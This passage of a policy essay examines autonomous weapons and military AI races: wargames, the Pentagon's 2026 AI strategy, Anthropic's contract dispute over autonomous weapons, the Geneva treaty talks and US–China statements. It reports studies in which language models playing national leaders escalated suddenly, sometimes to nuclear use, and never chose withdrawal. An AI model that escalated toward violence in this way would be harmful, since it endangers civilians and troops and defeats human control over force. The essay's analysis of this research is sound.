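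RAND called the study exploratory. A single game can show how a crisis might go wrong, but not how often that would happen. Autonomy also works as a signal only if the enemy knows which mode is on. The mode isn't visible from outside, so a government would have to announce it, and the enemy might think it was bluffing.

Breaking Defense reported in 2024 on a later tabletop exercise with larger uncrewed forces on both sides. The game was set six years ahead, with an American carrier group supporting the Philippines against China in the South China Sea. Both powers had many uncrewed submarines, boats and aircraft, some controlled by AI and others remotely by people. Remote operators perceive much less than a crew on the spot, even when their link works, so keeping a person in charge would not by itself prevent a misunderstanding at sea.

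CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* provides the best-designed evidence against this fear. In early 2023 CSIS ran crisis games as a randomized trial, varying what players knew about a rival's level of AI. These differences had no observable effect on strategy, and players kept combining diplomacy, economic pressure and other tools. This suggests that leaders don't panic merely because a rival has more AI. But people made the decisions in those games, so they were a weak test of what happens once machines on both sides have permission to fire.

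*Human vs. Machine* (2024) comes closer to the choice commanders would face. It put 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China and had them decide whether an AI weapon could fire automatically or only help with targeting. The researchers also ran the crisis with language models as players. A game that varied the rival's choice too would test directly whether people let AI weapons fire automatically because they expect the other side to do the same.

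Other experiments use language models in place of national leaders. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier study in which models ran eight countries in a simulated 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions. All five models tended to escalate suddenly, sometimes to nuclear use, although most of their actions were peaceful. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three models played opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. The models sometimes reduced violence but never chose accommodation or withdrawal.

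These results are a good reason not to let a language model manage a crisis. They are much weaker evidence about autonomous weapons, most of which recognize targets but do not plan strategy. All three models in the 2026 study also have successors, which may behave differently.

### The Pentagon's strategy

In an official order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has described military AI as a race. His department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, issued an AI strategy on January 9 that says "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). The strategy tells officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", where alignment is how well an AI system does what people intend. In the terms of the games, Hegseth has judged that falling behind is worse than making errors.

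The strategy sets up seven projects. One of them, Swarm Forge, pairs elite combat units with technology companies to find and test new ways of fighting with and against AI. Ender's Foundry builds simulations, and Open Arsenal is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". The published text contains no order for commanders to let a weapon choose its own targets, but the strategy also has a classified annex.

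The strategy mainly affects people who might slow the adoption of AI. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. In a January speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department now treated barriers in testing and contracting as "operational risks". Exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI and autonomy face a funding review. Under the strategy, officials must measure how fast they deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, but the published text includes no requirement to count mistaken attacks.

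Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not law. It is unclear whether the new board could waive the directive's senior review, because the strategy never mentions the directive, which has its own waiver procedure. The Senate committee's plan to write that review into law would settle this, since the board can't waive a law.

The strategy also requires the department to be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. That leaves little time to test each one for rare errors. Most of these models will do office work, analysis and planning, where a mistake matters less than in a weapon. But Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, see the spread of commercial language models through the department as changing who has the authority to make decisions.

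Hegseth is pushing harder than many of the officers in Lushenko's surveys would, but politicians and soldiers are not consistently on opposite sides. The senators who want operators to be able to take manual control also want more autonomy, and units at the front often want new tools sooner than headquarters can supply them.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The strategy gave procurement officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic's contracts had never covered mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, both of which are lawful or possibly lawful uses. The company defined fully autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets with no person in the loop.

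On February 26 its chief executive refused to give way. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power such weapons and would endanger American troops and civilians. He said the weapons could not exercise the judgment of trained soldiers and needed guardrails that did not yet exist. He also wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense," so he was not objecting to them in principle. He said he had offered to help make them more reliable, but the department had not accepted.

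The government's argument is mostly about who makes military decisions, and Amodei himself accepted that the department does, not private companies. The Pentagon sees no reason for a supplier to forbid a lawful use. Commanders also worry that software they depend on might refuse a task in the middle of a war, a concern that follows from the "always" side of the always/never dilemma. Appeals judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the department considered authorized and necessary.

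The Pentagon does not seem to have had such a weapon in mind. Horowitz told Schneider that, as far as he knew, it was not trying to get Anthropic to build autonomous weapons run by language models, and that he could hardly imagine one passing the Pentagon's review. The two sides were fighting over a possible future request, which Anthropic wanted to be able to refuse. The Pentagon did not want any supplier to have that power.

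The government had threatened to label the company a supply chain risk and to use emergency powers to force it to remove the limits. Amodei called the threats contradictory, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. The Pentagon announced the label on February 27 and confirmed it by letter on March 4. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said the label covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the department. American forces were reportedly still relying on Claude in Iran hours after the February 27 announcement.

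Hiebert recounts in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* that OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon the same day. The head of its robotics team resigned in protest. OpenAI's national security chief said the company would supply its models only through the cloud, which would keep them out of weapons. Horowitz sees some merit in this distinction, because an autonomous weapon generally has no data link and must carry its own software. But a model on a distant server could still propose targets, or assign them to drones that have a connection.

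The speed of the replacement suggests that one supplier's refusal does little to limit what an army can buy, and it may do more to discourage other suppliers from refusing. Luke Barnes, a researcher at New York University whom Hiebert quotes, warned of a "race to the bottom" in which the first company to drop its limits wins the contract. AI companies then face a pressure similar to that on the militaries they supply, because each risks losing to a rival that accepts fewer limits.

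Anthropic and the Pentagon have each won a ruling in court. In August a federal judge in California found Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case under a different law (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). That ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work.

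Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to reconsider. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarizes the company's argument that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. On November 20, before the court had announced a decision, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably rehear the case. None of these rulings decides whether fully autonomous weapons are safe or wise.

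### Russia, China and Ukraine

In May 2023 a Russian diplomat said in a United Nations debate that many delegations cared most about human control, but that "for the Russian Federation, the priorities are somewhat different". If Ukrainian investigators read the drone code from Zaporizhzhia correctly, Russia has begun to test autonomous targeting in combat. It is also trying to build more fiber-optic drones, which keep a pilot in control.

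China's position is less clear. China has sometimes expressed support for a ban, but its 2022 paper for the Geneva talks described the weapons it found unacceptable very narrowly. Among other things, such a weapon would have to be impossible to stop once started and able to learn to act in ways people did not expect. A weapon with a working off switch would fall outside that description, so China could support a ban on those terms and give up very little.

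Georgetown University researchers whose work Hiebert summarizes studied thousands of procurement requests from the Chinese military since 2022. They found prototypes of AI that can identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space. Procurement requests show what a military wants to try, but not what it has fielded or how much freedom it will give the machines. The researchers also suggested that China's leaders, who have purged more than half of the military's top officers since 2022, may want AI partly because they distrust the rest. Such distrust might lead a leader to prefer software to a general even without a foreign rival.

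Ukraine has the strongest military reason of the three to delegate. It is fighting for survival against an enemy that may be testing autonomous targeting, yet it has not openly dropped its reported ban on AI in the final stage of attacks on people. If the account of its secret test near Bakhmut is true, the ban alone does not show what its forces have been willing to try.

### The Geneva conference

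Governments showed more of what they wanted at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, held in Geneva in November 2026. The convention restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, including one that bans blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision.

Most members wanted to start negotiating a binding agreement. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, arguing that existing humanitarian law was enough (Le Poidevin, 2026, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries worldwide in favor of binding rules and about a dozen against (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). In a narrower count during the conference, the group found 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating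 one.

Russia held up the first day of talks with a dispute over observers' rights, according to *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026). A clear majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the two countries gradually weakened the proposal. By Thursday evening, the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". The Russian delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

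At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, a weaker draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 they had been removed. The conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to the legal news service Jurist, a group of experts will work on it in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether it should be binding. The Swiss presidency called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

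The United States preferred voluntary norms to an immediate treaty, whereas Russia raised procedural objections and insisted that current law already governs the technology. Either position leaves a government free to change its mind.

A state that wants every army to keep human control could still vote against a treaty, because in the trust game a promise that nobody can check does not make it safe to hold back. But the dispute Løvold and Jurist describe is about whether to negotiate and whether the result should be binding, not about inspections. If fear of cheating had been the main obstacle, Washington or Moscow would probably have asked for ways to detect it.

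Support for a treaty doesn't prove restraint either. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for binding rules. Most of them face no powerful enemy that is racing to build such weapons, so they would lose little from a ban. Sauer makes a similar point about blinding lasers, which governments could give up easily because the lasers were a niche weapon. Autonomy, by contrast, could improve almost every weapon an army has.

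A narrower rule might be easier to agree on. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, along with systems that people can't adequately understand, predict or control. Armed forces could then keep automatic missile defenses. Sauer argues that the human control required should depend on the setting. Under this approach, a frigate could briefly fire on its own at incoming missiles, but a person should trigger every shot from a tank in a city.

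### After the Trump–Xi talks

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reported that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, noted that no written statement from the talks contained that agreement.

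A promise to keep humans "involved" could mean that a person approves every target, or only that an officer switches the weapon on. Both governments could field a drone that hunts tanks by itself and say they had kept the promise. That promise is also much vaguer than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which was about the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Even a vague statement can help if both leaders are playing the trust game, because each has a reason to be truthful about wanting restraint and some reason to believe the other. In a race, a leader who planned to delegate would also claim to want restraint, to slow the rival down. According to Axios, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents after the leaders' September summit. This may be more useful than a statement, because two governments that can't verify each other's software could use it to explain a mistaken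 attack, if events move slowly enough for them to talk.

### Wanting the weapon and wanting the option

Much of this conduct is consistent with two aims. A state may intend to let its weapons choose targets, or it may only want to be able to do so if a war goes badly or a rival does it first.

| What a state does | If it wants to use the weapon | If it wants to keep the option |
|---|---|---|
| Opposes a binding ban | Expected | Expected |
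| Builds an autonomous mode | Expected | Expected |
| Accepts voluntary limits | Less likely | Likely |
| Offers inspections in exchange for limits | Unlikely | Possible |
| Uses the mode when a person could decide in time | Expected | Unexpected |

American policy fits better with keeping the option open. The Pentagon fought Anthropic over a use it apparently had no plans for, and American diplomats preferred norms that a later president could drop. American support for such norms has already shifted with a change of president. The United States signed a joint declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in Seoul in 2024, but refused to sign the next one, in Spain, after Trump had replaced Biden. China endorsed the first such declaration, in 2023, but neither of the two that followed.

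The case that Russia wants to use the weapon is somewhat stronger, because of the strike in Zaporizhzhia and because its diplomats objected even to the word "negotiate". But the case still rests on one disputed reading of some code and on a negotiating position that would also make sense if Russia only wanted to keep the option open. Ukraine's reported ban, its tests and its talks about looser rules suggest that its government hopes not to give weapons the authority to kill but is preparing to do so.

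A military that has the option of an autonomous mode can come to use it habitually, as the Army did with Patriot's automatic mode after the 1991 Gulf War. The option also affects a rival before anyone uses it. If China can see that American drones have an autonomous mode but cannot tell whether it is on, Chinese planners will probably prepare for it to be on. American planners who see those preparations will then have a new reason to turn it on.
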